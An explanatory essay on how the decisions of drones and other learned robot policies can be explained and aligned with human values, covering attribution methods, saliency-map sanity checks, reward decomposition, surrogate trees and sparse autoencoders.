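# Explainable and Values-Aligned Decisions in Drones and Other Autonomous Machines

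## What do explainability and aligned values ask of a drone?

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. A person on the ground steers some drones with control sticks, while others fly a route programmed in advance. Still others choose their own movements in flight, using software trained on examples or by trial and error. The Norwegian government's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance*, a policy text on civil drones, lists powerline inspection, emergency response and delivery among their uses, and describes the pilot's job as moving from direct control to supervision.

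Supervision requires a machine to be both explainable and aligned with human values. Explainability means that people can find out why the machine chose one action over another. Alignment means that the choice gives due weight to what people care about. A drone can meet either requirement without meeting the other, though the two are easily confused.

An invented case helps to distinguish them. A drone is carrying blood to a hospital, where a patient needs it soon. Partway there, the battery turns out to be weaker than the flight plan assumed. The direct route crosses a busy street, and a longer one follows a river. If the drone comes down over the street, it may hit someone. Coming down over the river would probably hurt nobody, but the blood would be lost, and the extra distance makes the battery more likely to run out. The software has to pick a route, and nobody on the ground knows that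 it is doing so. An operator, who supervises the drone and can intervene, is watching from a control room.

### From camera to motor

Engineers traditionally build a drone's decision system as a chain of separate programs. Perception finds what matters for flight in the raw sensor data, such as the outline of a building in a camera image. State estimation combines those findings with data from other sensors to calculate where the drone is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. A planner picks a path to the goal, and a controller converts the path into motor commands many times a second. Each program's output is something a person can read. On the blood flight, an engineer could open the planner's output and see the river route, its length and the battery charge it would use.

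*DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on fast quadrotors (drones with four rotors), describes such chains as effective and interpretable, but notes that engineers tune each module separately, so an error in one can carry into the next. The opposite design is a single network that maps sensor readings straight to motor commands. *E2E-Fly* (2026) argues that skipping the intermediate calculations reduces delay and stops errors from spreading between modules. It also leaves fewer intermediate results for people to inspect. Many designs fall between the two, and *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for quadrotor navigation, groups them by which links a neural network replaces: perception alone, perception with planning (the drone then navigates without an explicit map), control alone, planning with control, or all of them.

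A network that selects a machine's actions is a learned policy, a function that engineers train to turn what the machine senses into what it does next. Such a policy can be very small. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose policy has three layers of 64 neurons each. A separate network finds the gates in the camera image, and a filter combines these detections with a model of the drone to estimate the drone's state. The policy turns that state into motor commands 500 times a second.

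They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions in a simulator and training shifts it towards the actions that earned more reward. The reward is a number, and the policy's task is to make its sum over time as large as possible. For another racing drone from the same university, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, used this one at each step:

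reward = 5 × progress − rotation penalty + 30 × gate bonus

Progress is the number of metres by which the drone has closed in on the next gate since the previous step. The rotation penalty rises steeply with how fast the drone spins. The gate bonus is one at the centre of a gate and falls to zero at its edge, and a full bonus is worth as much as six metres of progress. The formula has no penalty for hitting a gate, but a collision ends the flight and so rules out any further reward. The formula also has no term for where the camera points, yet the trained policy turned the camera towards the gates.

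SkyDreamer also has a world model, which learns to predict what will happen after an action. On the blood drone, a world model might predict how far the battery voltage will drop if the drone climbs. Verraest and colleagues use theirs mainly to train the policy, which practices on predicted stretches of 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds of flight, with no feedback from the simulator. Other machines use a world model during operation to predict the results of several actions before carrying one out.

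A vision-language-action model is a much larger network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives "Fly to the red building" as an example instruction for a drone. The network produces a short run of position commands, the drone flies them, and the network uses a new image to produce the next run. In the basic design, no complete route exists beforehand for anyone to inspect. The paper defines success by the last observation of the flight, which scores one if it satisfies the instruction and zero if it does not. Crossing the busy street and following the river therefore score the same, provided both end at the hospital.

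### What changes when the output is a movement

A user can check or ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but once a drone falls on a pavement, it may be too late to correct the mistake. This is the most obvious difference between chatbots and drones, and it makes the other differences matter more.

Time limits what a human supervisor can approve. SkyDreamer reached 21 metres a second in real flights and issues 90 sets of motor commands a second. A delivery drone may well fly more slowly, but no person could approve its motor commands one at a time. A person can approve slower decisions, such as the choice of route. The operator is in the loop if the blood drone must wait for consent before it commits to the street or the river, and on the loop if the drone commits by itself while the operator watches and can stop it.

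The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems along similar lines. In the scale EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, level 0 software gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision, level 1 software assists a person, level 2 software acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 software operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. An operator who has two seconds to approve a route, from a screen that shows only an arrow, has little real oversight. Guidance for learned policies is still new, and in June 2026 EASA released for consultation a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning.

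The drone also acts on uncertain information about the world. In reinforcement learning, the full situation is called the state, and when a system receives only part of it, that part is called an observation (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The two differ widely in cities. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of simulated drone flights over Manhattan, lists the causes: tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals, gusts funnel down the streets, and cranes hide what lies behind them. The blood drone can therefore only estimate its position and remaining charge, and an honest explanation of its choice would have to include how accurate those estimates were.

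A drone also affects the people below it. Unlike a chatbot user, who starts the conversation, a person crossing the street did not agree to have a drone with a weak battery overhead and may not notice it. The Norwegian government raises the same point about drone cameras, which can collect personal data without the knowledge or consent of the people they film, and about the noise of repeated flights near homes. The user's instructions alone cannot account for bystanders' interests, so someone has to build those interests into the drone.

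### What counts as an explanation

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) observes that there is no detailed, reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system, and that the overlap between explainability and transparency is unclear. Three things still need separate names.

An explanation is information that a particular person receives about why a system chose one action and not another. The definition includes the alternative because people who ask why a system did something tend to want to know why it did that rather than something else, even if they don't say so. For example, "the battery is low" does not answer an operator who wants to know why the drone turned towards the river rather than the street, because the battery would be just as low over the street.

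For an operator, transparency is how much of a system's goals, reasoning and predictions the display shows. A screen that shows both routes, the remaining charge and the predicted arrival times is fairly transparent, but the operator may still not see why the system chose one route. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which presents a draft standard from an international engineering association, defines transparency more broadly as any honest and relevant transfer of information from a system or its designers to the people concerned. It uses "explainability" only for the part that non-experts can follow.

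Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually caused the output. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, call it veracity and make it a basic requirement, because an explanation with invented reasons can mislead and so be worse than none. Suppose the operator's screen reads "river route: fewer people below", but the drone chose the river because the wind was weaker there. The message is plausible, so the operator has little reason to doubt it and will wrongly predict the next flight, when the wind has changed. Winikoff and colleagues describe a way to check for this by varying the stated reason in hypothetical scenarios and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. If engineers empty the street in a simulator and the drone still takes the river, the message looks false.

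### Who is asking, and how long they have

Four people might want to know why the blood drone chose as it did, and one text would not serve them all.

The engineer who trained the policy wants to know how it behaves in general, and which part to change. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) shows how this differs from the operator's interest, using a system that scans drone images for abnormal behaviour and raises an alarm. The operator asks why the behaviour departs from the normal pattern, while the developer asks how the model came to detect it as an anomaly, because the alarm may be false. Engineers also have time for detailed, repeated analysis, which can take days. The world model in SkyDreamer outputs readable estimates of position and speed, so Verraest and colleagues can replay a recorded flight through a corrected model and look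 for the improvement without flying again.

The operator has seconds to read an explanation and decide whether to step in, or less than a second if the drone is already losing height. Even a faithful explanation is useless to the operator if the drone crosses the street before they finish reading it. The explanation needs to cover only what the drone is about to do, what the alternative was, and whether there is reason to intervene.

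An accident investigator starts work after the accident and may have months to complete it. Winfield and colleagues say that investigators need to know the events that led up to the accident and, ideally, how the machine was making decisions beforehand. They consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential. Investigators can use far more material than an operator can, but only if someone arranged before the flight to keep it.

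The person on the ground has no display and perhaps no technical knowledge. For bystanders, the lowest level of the draft standard requires only that a machine be recognisable as an autonomous system and identify itself when it interacts with anyone. Higher levels add warnings about the data it records. These requirements are modest, since a pedestrian injured by the drone would want to know why it was over the street at all, and a description of network layers would not tell her.

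These roles overlap in practice. In an interview study by Winikoff and colleagues, people took up the viewpoints of several roles at different times. An operator will surely ask an investigator's questions after a near miss. The division by time is clearer, and EASA's 2024 guidance separates explainability during operations from explainability for development and for analysis after operations.

### Values, constraints and the gap between reasons and conduct

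A value is something people think matters in a choice. In the blood flight, the values include the patient's life, the safety and privacy of people in the street, and perhaps fairness, if the short route always crosses the same neighbourhood. A value can affect what a learned policy does only if it is part of the policy's training or the rules around it. It can be a term in the reward, such as a preference for routes with few people below, which a large enough gain in other terms can outweigh. It can also be a hard constraint, such as "never fly over a crowd", which an action must meet whatever reward it would bring. That constraint would hold even if the patient were certain to die without the blood. Whether it should hold in that case is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

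A drone doesn't learn to protect what engineers leave out of its training objective. Verraest and colleagues encountered a harmless example. Their early policies switched the motors between full power and none, which worked well in simulation but would have overheated or burnt real motors, because the training objective didn't account for the motors' health. They added a term for smoothness. People under a flight path can be left out of an objective in the same way, but without a burnt motor to reveal the omission.

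A drone can explain itself and still act on bad values. The policy in *Interpretable group gated priority traces* divides its inputs into seven groups, among them wind, signal coverage and distance to obstacles, and reports at every step how heavily it weights each group so that supervisors can see the drone's priorities. But the study's simulated Manhattan has no pedestrians or vehicles on its streets and sidewalks, only the buildings are solid, and none of the seven groups represents people. Over a busy street, such a drone could report its priorities accurately without the report mentioning the people below. The design suits the study's question, which was how a policy divides priority among its sensors. But a supervisor could understandably make the mistake of treating the readable display as evidence of good judgement.

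In the reverse case, a drone acts well but cannot give a reason. In April 2025 the MonoRace drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 100 kilometres an hour. It did well by the standard of that contest, but it came third in a separate race against other drones because it had no means of avoiding a collision with them. Bahnam and colleagues kept state estimation as a separate module, so an engineer can look up where the drone calculated itself to be at any moment. The engineer cannot look up why that position led to the four motor commands that followed, because the policy consists of three layers of unlabelled numbers.

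## How can the choices of a learned flight policy be explained?

Engineers can investigate a learned policy's choice by rerunning the policy on the same scene with one change, such as no obstacle or less wind, and recording how the command changes. Most of the methods in this section rely on such comparisons, so engineers can use them without knowing what any number inside the network represents.

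### Dividing one turn among its inputs

An attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a drone turns 12 degrees, and its policy has only two inputs, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the wind. Engineers run the policy four times, replacing any input they leave out with a neutral value (a clear path or still air). The drone flies straight when both inputs are neutral. It turns 6 degrees with the obstacle alone, 2 degrees with the wind alone, and 12 degrees with both.

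The obstacle alone turns the drone 6 degrees and the wind alone turns it 2, but together they turn it 12. The extra 4 degrees appear only when both inputs are present, perhaps because the wind is blowing the drone towards the obstacle, and it isn't obvious which input should get credit for them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, assigns credit by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. The obstacle adds 6 degrees if it comes first and 10 (from 2 to 12) if it comes second, so its credit is 8. The wind adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its credit is 4, and the two credits sum to the full 12 degrees.

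For n inputs, the credit φ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the policy's output when only those inputs have their real values. The sum runs over every such group. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs the fraction is always one half, which gives the averages above.

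The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, is a measure that takes less computation. He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, point out that it can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. For example, if a drone is already turning as hard as its software allows, moving the obstacle a little closer doesn't change the turn, so the gradient is zero even though the obstacle caused the turn.

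Shapley values avoid this problem but have two others. First, the number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input, reaching about a million with 20 inputs. He and colleagues therefore use DeepSHAP, which approximates the values in a single backward pass through the network. Second, someone has to choose the neutral values. He and colleagues chose a view with no obstacles and a motionless drone, 70 metres from its goal and pointing straight at it. Given those inputs, their network still commanded a turn of about 4 degrees a second to the right. The attribution can't account for that turn, because it only divides up the difference between the network's actual output and its output for the neutral inputs.

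Their drone flew among stones in a simulator. Its network received a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and six numbers, including the drone's speed and its angle to the goal. Ten times a second, the network set the drone's forward, climbing and turning speeds. The drone reached the goal without a collision in about 75% of flights. For each decision, the system produced a short caption and a heat map. At the start of one flight, the caption described the drone slowing down, keeping its height and turning right, and the system attributed this decision mostly to the angle to the goal. At step 53, the drone slowed, climbed and turned right. The system attributed this decision to the image, and the heat map marked the edge of a stone.

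These explanations seem sensible, but the captions are easy to misread. "Slow down" means slower than the reference command of 3.71 metres a second, not slower than the drone is flying, so the caption can appear over a drone that has only just taken off. He and colleagues also admit that some of the explanations make no sense, and they call attribution shallow because it doesn't show how the network combines its inputs. The explanations in the paper describe a network that flew only in simulation. To fly a real drone around a tree outdoors, they used a network retrained in a different simulator to fly at a fixed height.

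### Heat maps

A heat map like the one over the stone is called a saliency map. It colours each part of an image by how strongly that part affects the network's output. Researchers calculate the effect from gradients, or they blur one region at a time or paint over a whole object and run the network again.

The same technique can explain what a machine detects before it decides anything. Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why a detector drew a box around part of an image and gave it a label such as "bus". One of the methods divides the area into patches, hides different combinations of them, and compares the detector's new box with the original. An approximation to the Shapley formula then gives more credit for the detection to the patches that make a larger difference.

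Hogan also tested whether the maps would reveal a planted fault, training one detector on images with a marker added to the cars and a control detector on images without it. If the maps work, they should highlight the marker for the first detector but not for the control. This is a much better test than judging whether a map looks reasonable, because the experimenter knows in advance what the detector is likely to rely on.

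Saliency can also be computed for inputs other than images. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) describe a prototype that steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. Its network estimates the total future reward of three actions (5 degrees left, straight on, 5 degrees right), and the aircraft takes the action with the highest estimate. At every step, they calculate the gradient of that estimate with respect to each of six inputs and show the results as bars. The bars for the zone's coordinates peak while the aircraft passes near the zone, and the bar for the target is the largest on the final approach. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

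I would be a poor reason to accept that interpretation that the bars rise and fall where one would expect.

The zone's centre never moves, so two of the six inputs are constants, and the network could not learn what a different position would mean. A tall bar for a constant input may reflect little more than arbitrary weights left over from training. The gradient also measures how each input affects the estimated value of the situation, not how the three actions compare, so an input that raises all three estimates equally gets a tall bar without influencing the choice. Engineers could test this account of the aircraft's priorities by moving the zone. If the aircraft still flew around the old position, the account would be false.

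### Splitting the expected reward

An operator who asks why a drone chose the river route wants to compare two routes. Reward decomposition suits that question better than a method that divides up a single output. According to He and colleagues, who credit the technique to Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), it splits the reward into meaningful types so that people can compare actions by their trade-offs.

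Suppose the blood drone's reward has three parts: time, energy and the people below. For each route, the drone predicts the total it will collect of each part (the numbers are invented):

| | Street | River | River minus street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Energy | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| People below | −7 | −0.5 | +6.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The drone takes the river because that route scores 1.5 and the street scores 1. The last column shows where the difference comes from. Compared with the street, the river loses 4 points on time and 2 on energy, but gains 6.5 by exposing fewer people to a falling drone. The operator's screen could read "river: fewer people below, but slower and with more battery use". It could also show that the decision was close, since the street would have won with 1.6 if the people there had lowered its score by 6.4 points rather than 7.

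To build such a table, engineers write the reward as a sum of separate terms, as Verraest and colleagues did for their racing drone, and train a separate prediction for each term. The explanation is faithful if the drone chooses by comparing the totals. A policy that turns sensor readings straight into motor commands does not compare totals. Engineers can still train predictions alongside it, but the table would then show which action has the highest predicted total, which may not be why the drone acted as it did.

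The table also has rows only for what the engineers included in the reward. If they left out people, the street would score 8 points to the river's 2, and the drone would take the street and correctly report that this route was faster and used less energy. A row can also be wrong. The river's −0.5 might come from an old map that doesn't show a festival on the bank, and the table wouldn't reveal the error.

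Mehmeti and colleagues publish their reward terms, such as penalties of 200 for entering the no-fly zone and 2 for moving away from the target. From these, a controller can learn what the designers rewarded, but not what reward the network predicts for turning left rather than right. The researchers plan to add a decomposition later.

### What would have had to differ?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in circumstances that would have led the machine to choose differently. For the blood drone, it might be "with the battery at 60% instead of 45%, the drone would have crossed the street". Engineers can find one by changing the inputs a little at a time, rerunning the policy, and keeping the smallest change that reverses the choice.

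An attribution doesn't show what the drone would do if an input were absent. For the 12-degree turn, the attribution credited 4 degrees to the wind. An operator might conclude that the drone would turn 8 degrees on a calm day, but it would turn 6. Four of the 12 degrees occur only when both inputs are present, so all four disappear without wind. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two inputs.

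Counterfactuals are close to how people ask questions, but the smallest change isn't always a useful one. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) note in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that noise too faint for a person to see can change a network's output. An explanation like "the drone would have turned left if these forty pixels had been slightly darker" may be true, but an operator couldn't use it. They mention one remedy by Olson and colleagues, who trained a network to generate altered game scenes in which the player acts differently. The problem is smaller for a drone with a few named inputs, though some combinations are still impossible. For example, a stronger headwind would also drain the battery.

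Saulières reports that methods of this kind are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning. Mehmeti and colleagues list them as future work.

### A readable copy of the policy

Engineers can also train a second, simpler model to imitate the policy, and explain that model instead. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, did this for software that keeps simulated airliners apart. Every 12 seconds, a network advises each aircraft to slow down, speed up or hold its speed. The researchers recorded the network's inputs and advice, then trained a soft decision tree to reproduce the advice from the inputs.

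An ordinary decision tree asks a yes-or-no question at each branch, such as whether the nearest aircraft is within ten miles. A soft decision tree weighs all the inputs at once:

probability of going left = σ(β × (weights · inputs))

The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. The function σ converts that sum into a number between zero and one, and β sets how sharply that number shifts from one end to the other. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds fixed probabilities for the three kinds of advice.

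Guo and colleagues measured how often the best version of the tree gave the same advice as the network. With three levels of branches, it matched one network in 91% of situations in one test airspace and 95% in the other. It matched a second network in 79% of situations in both airspaces. Advice chosen at random would match in a third of situations. So for the second network, about one explanation in five would have explained advice that the network did not give.

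A tree with a single branch has only two leaves, so it can give at most two of the three kinds of advice. One such tree still matched the first network in 89% of situations in the second airspace. That agreement must come largely from common, easy situations, so even the higher agreement figures don't show how well a tree copies rare decisions, which may be the ones an operator most needs to understand.

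On the controller's screen, the system highlights the input with the largest weight at each branch along the path. In one example, an aircraft slows down near an intersection, and the system highlights three distances: the aircraft's distance to its destination, another aircraft's distance to its destination, and the gap to the nearest aircraft. The gap is a plausible reason to slow down. But the weights don't change between situations, so the system always highlights the same three inputs for the same path, even when one of them is close to zero and contributed almost nothing.

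Guo and colleagues give certification agencies a different tool, which makes 1,000 small random changes to the aircraft's positions and speeds and estimates how each affects the network's advice. In a group of three aircraft flying in line on one route, the middle one became more likely to be advised to speed up as the one behind came closer, and to slow down as the one in front came closer. A second group of three showed the same pattern. A pattern like this is more useful to a certifier than an explanation of one decision, because a certifier can use it to predict what the network will do next time, and anyone with the simulator can check it.

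### From numbers to sentences

Few operators want to read a table of credits, but a language model can turn one into a sentence. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (Meer, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this on drones that use the mobile phone network. A flying drone has a clear line of sight to many cell towers and tends to switch between them too often. The learned policy cut the median number of switches from 75 to 12.

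One study used DeepSHAP to find what drove a learned flight policy's decisions, both in simulation and on data from about 90 real flights. In both, the amount of data waiting to be sent had the most influence, followed by the drone's position. Signal quality and strength ranked differently on the real data. That change in ranking is useful to engineers, whether or not it helps operators, because it shows where the simulator differs from the real network.

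The language model receives the policy's scores for each action, the inputs, the attributions and some context such as the time. In the paper's example, it explains a switch by saying that the new tower's signal was 40% stronger and that the empty buffer kept disruption low. The remark about disruption sounds like a purpose, but an attribution gives only the amount by which the buffer raised or lowered a score, so the language model has to supply the purpose itself.

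Meer and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent things, and propose fixed templates, confidence scores and checks by operators. Templates seem the safest of these. A template that only names the two largest attributions reads stiffly, but it can't add any other reason. If an attribution is wrong, the explanation will still be wrong, and its wording won't reveal the error.

He, Guo, Mehmeti and their colleagues wrote explanations for non-experts, pilots and controllers but did not test them on people. Hogan, Meer and their colleagues describe evaluations that use detectors, images and flight data. The user tests of saliency maps and reward explanations were done on other systems. For the drone and air traffic systems described here, the main evidence that the explanations help anyone is that they look reasonable.

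### Why looking reasonable is not enough

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's reasonable appearance proves little about whether it explains the network. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output, until the networks had lost everything they had learned. A map that explains what a network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

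In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a bird might be labelled as a truck, and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise its examples and did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps, too, should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the patterns a network has detected by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Such maps are convincing because people look for outlines of objects, but a neat outline of a stone on a drone operator's screen could come from a network that has learned nothing about stones.

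*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the failing methods had scored well on other common measures. Researchers have since extended the checks to networks closer to those on drones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both checks to object detectors, and Hogan includes versions of both for a detector trained on drone images. But He and colleagues report no such check for their heat maps.

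A saliency map can depend on what the network learned and still mislead people about its behaviour. Atrey and colleagues studied how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing policies. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on the maps, and only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims by changing the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the saliency map lights up around a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the bright area did not reliably move with the tunnel. In Amidar, a game of pursuit, observers expected enemies near the player to light up more and thought they saw this pattern. Measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and brightness,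 and moving the enemies closer made no difference.

Another experiment in Amidar is more favourable to the maps. The map highlighted the displayed score, although a player doesn't need to look at it. When Atrey and colleagues changed the score at random during play, the policy did worse, so it did rely on the score. But the map looked much the same whether or not the change hurt performance, so it didn't show how the score influenced the policy.

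### Replies, and policies simple enough to read

These results count against particular methods, and engineers can sensibly use those that pass, but passing is only a minimum requirement. Mehmeti and colleagues use plain gradients, which pass, but their bars for the fixed no-fly zone are still hard to interpret.

Which methods fail the check is also open to dispute, because the result depends on how similarity between maps is measured. Adebayo and colleagues found that for some methods, including integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after much of the network had been randomised. The map looked unchanged if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and completely different if they took that into account. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which runs the check on a newer type of image classifier, also finds more similarity with one statistical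 measure than with another, though its maps change considerably overall.

Atrey and colleagues defend saliency maps more modestly, as tools for exploring rather than explaining. Researchers can use a map to form hypotheses about what affects a policy's choices, then test them by experiment. This seems right to me for engineers, who have a simulator and the time to run those tests.

 
An operator with a few seconds to decide has neither, and will take the map as the explanation.

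A more radical approach is to train a policy that people can read, so that no separate explanation is needed. Saulières counts 54 works that build readable policies directly, in forms such as rules, equations and decision trees, and 34 that train a readable copy of an unreadable policy. When the policy is a short list of rules, the explanation can't be unfaithful, because people read the same rules that control the machine.

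The usual objection to readable policies is that they perform worse. To keep their network's performance, He and colleagues chose to explain it after training. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests a way to get some of both readability and performance. It maps which actions a network chose in which situations when resolving conflicts between drones flying in layers above a city. The network often acted early to prevent conflicts, which the study linked to fewer knock-on conflicts than conventional methods cause. Engineers could add this early action to those conventional methods, which people can already follow, and leave the network out of the aircraft.

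Readability also depends on size. Each branch of Guo and colleagues' tree weighs seven features for each of six aircraft, and few controllers could follow three such branches in the 12 seconds between pieces of advice. Rules also need inputs that people can name. A short set of rules could plausibly choose between the street and the river, because that choice depends on a few quantities that an engineer can list, such as charge, wind and the number of people below. But counting the people in a camera image still takes a large network, and the rules could choose wrongly if its count were wrong.

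## What can be read from inside the model that flies the drone?

A network that counts people in a camera image calculates thousands of intermediate numbers before it reaches a total. Engineers can record all of these numbers, but they are not labeled with what they represent. One of them may rise just as much when the battery is low as when a wall is close.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) traces this to superposition, in which a policy represents far more quantities than a layer of the network has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. Suppose a layer with only two numbers has to represent an obstacle ahead, wind from the left and a low battery. Training could give the obstacle the direction (1, 0), the wind (−0.5, 0.87) and the low battery (−0.5, −0.87). An engineer who watches only the first number can't tell wind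 from a low battery, because both lower it by the same amount.

### Finding the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that engineers train to recover such directions from recordings of a layer. *Llama Scope* (2024), which applied the method to a language model, uses the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here x is the list of numbers in the layer. The encoder turns x into a longer list f, the code, with one number for each feature the autoencoder has found. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number in the code and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training sets E, D, b and c.

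In the invented layer, an obstacle of strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). An encoder that compares x with each of the three directions gets 2 for the obstacle and −1 each for the wind and the battery. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0). The code replaces the layer's two mixed numbers with separate numbers for the obstacle, the wind and the battery.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

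loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, weighted by λ. Without the sparsity term, the codes (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) would be equally good, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts and both codes reconstruct (2, 0) exactly. The numbers add up to 5 in the first code and 2 in the second, so the sparsity term favours the second, which represents an obstacle and nothing else. Most of the robot studies below replace this term with a rule that keeps only the largest numbers in the code, usually about 64 of them, and sets the rest to zero.

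*RAVEL* (2024), a comparison of methods for language models, points out that the features have no obvious meanings at this stage. Researchers label a feature by looking at the situations in which its number is high. They can read the text when studying a language model, but with a robot they have to watch video, which is slower and more ambiguous. A feature that peaks whenever the gripper closes might represent the gripper, the object in it, or the halfway point of the task.

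To find out whether a feature causes anything, researchers change it while the robot is running. If z is the feature's number in the code and d is its direction, they replace x with

x + (α − 1) × z × d

Setting α to 0 turns the feature off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 1.5 increases its strength by 50%. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* because it leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If engineers turned off a drone's supposed obstacle feature and the drone still swerved around a crane, they would have to doubt the label or suspect that other features carry the same information.

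### Steering robot arms from inside

An early attempt to steer vision-language-action models in this way, in September 2025, did not use an autoencoder. These models are built from networks trained on images and text, and many of their neurons still favour particular words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, grouped neurons that favour words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" and held their activity at a fixed value. In ten simulated tasks with a model called OpenVLA, the robot arm's hand moved 28% further on average when the activity of the "fast" neurons was raised than when that of the "slow" neurons was. This compares the two interventions with each other, so it doesn't show that raising the "fast" neurons made the arm faster than usual.

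Häon and colleagues also tested a physical arm, a UR5, using a different model. Raising the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, but raising the "high" neurons made little difference. "Slow" and "fast" showed the same pattern, though in that test the arm executed only the unsteered commands, while the computer calculated what the steered model would have commanded at each moment. They suggest that the arm's normal movement may already count as high and fast for the model. They also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a difference that would matter for the safety of people below a drone.

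A label such as "pick up the soup" can be ambiguous in another way, because the model might represent either the task or a path to the place where the soup stood in training. To distinguish the two, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a model's internal numbers during one task and used them to overwrite its numbers during another, with a different scene and instruction. The robot arm should have looked for the first task's object in the new scene if the recorded numbers represented a task, or repeated the old movements if they represented a path.

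The arm mostly repeated the old movements. With the model π0.5 in simulation, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases, excluding near ties. Two other models scored above 96%, although the lowest of the three rates falls to 53% if near ties are included. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 scored only 52% and 57%, so the effect depends heavily on how a model is built.

Grant and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm running π0.5. When they wrote the numbers from a block-stacking task into the model, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse switch worked in 18 of 26 trials. The arm never switched tasks without the intervention. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials and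 closed on air or whatever else was there.

Grant and colleagues think this is why such models fail when someone moves an object slightly. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the same arm went to the object's new position when nobody overwrote the model's numbers. The layers they overwrote clearly hold coordinates, but the model may well recalculate them from each new image.

Their tests with instructions show more clearly that a policy's internal state can mislead someone trying to read its reasons. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the numbers in a late layer alone, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, the arm completed it in 97% of 30 trials. An engineer who looked only at that layer could easily have concluded that the robot was following the instruction.

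### When a good reconstruction breaks the robot

An autoencoder can also capture nearly all the variation in a layer's numbers and still lose information the robot needs to act. Jin and colleagues trained one on a middle layer of OpenVLA that captured 99.9% of the variation, but when they replaced the layer with its reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA builds each action from seven choices among 256 values, so a tiny error can change a choice to a neighbouring value, and the errors build up over the task. The arm typically stopped and, because the camera image then no longer changed, did not start moving again. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% in the same test. Jin and colleagues judge their autoencoders by running the robot on the reconstruction.

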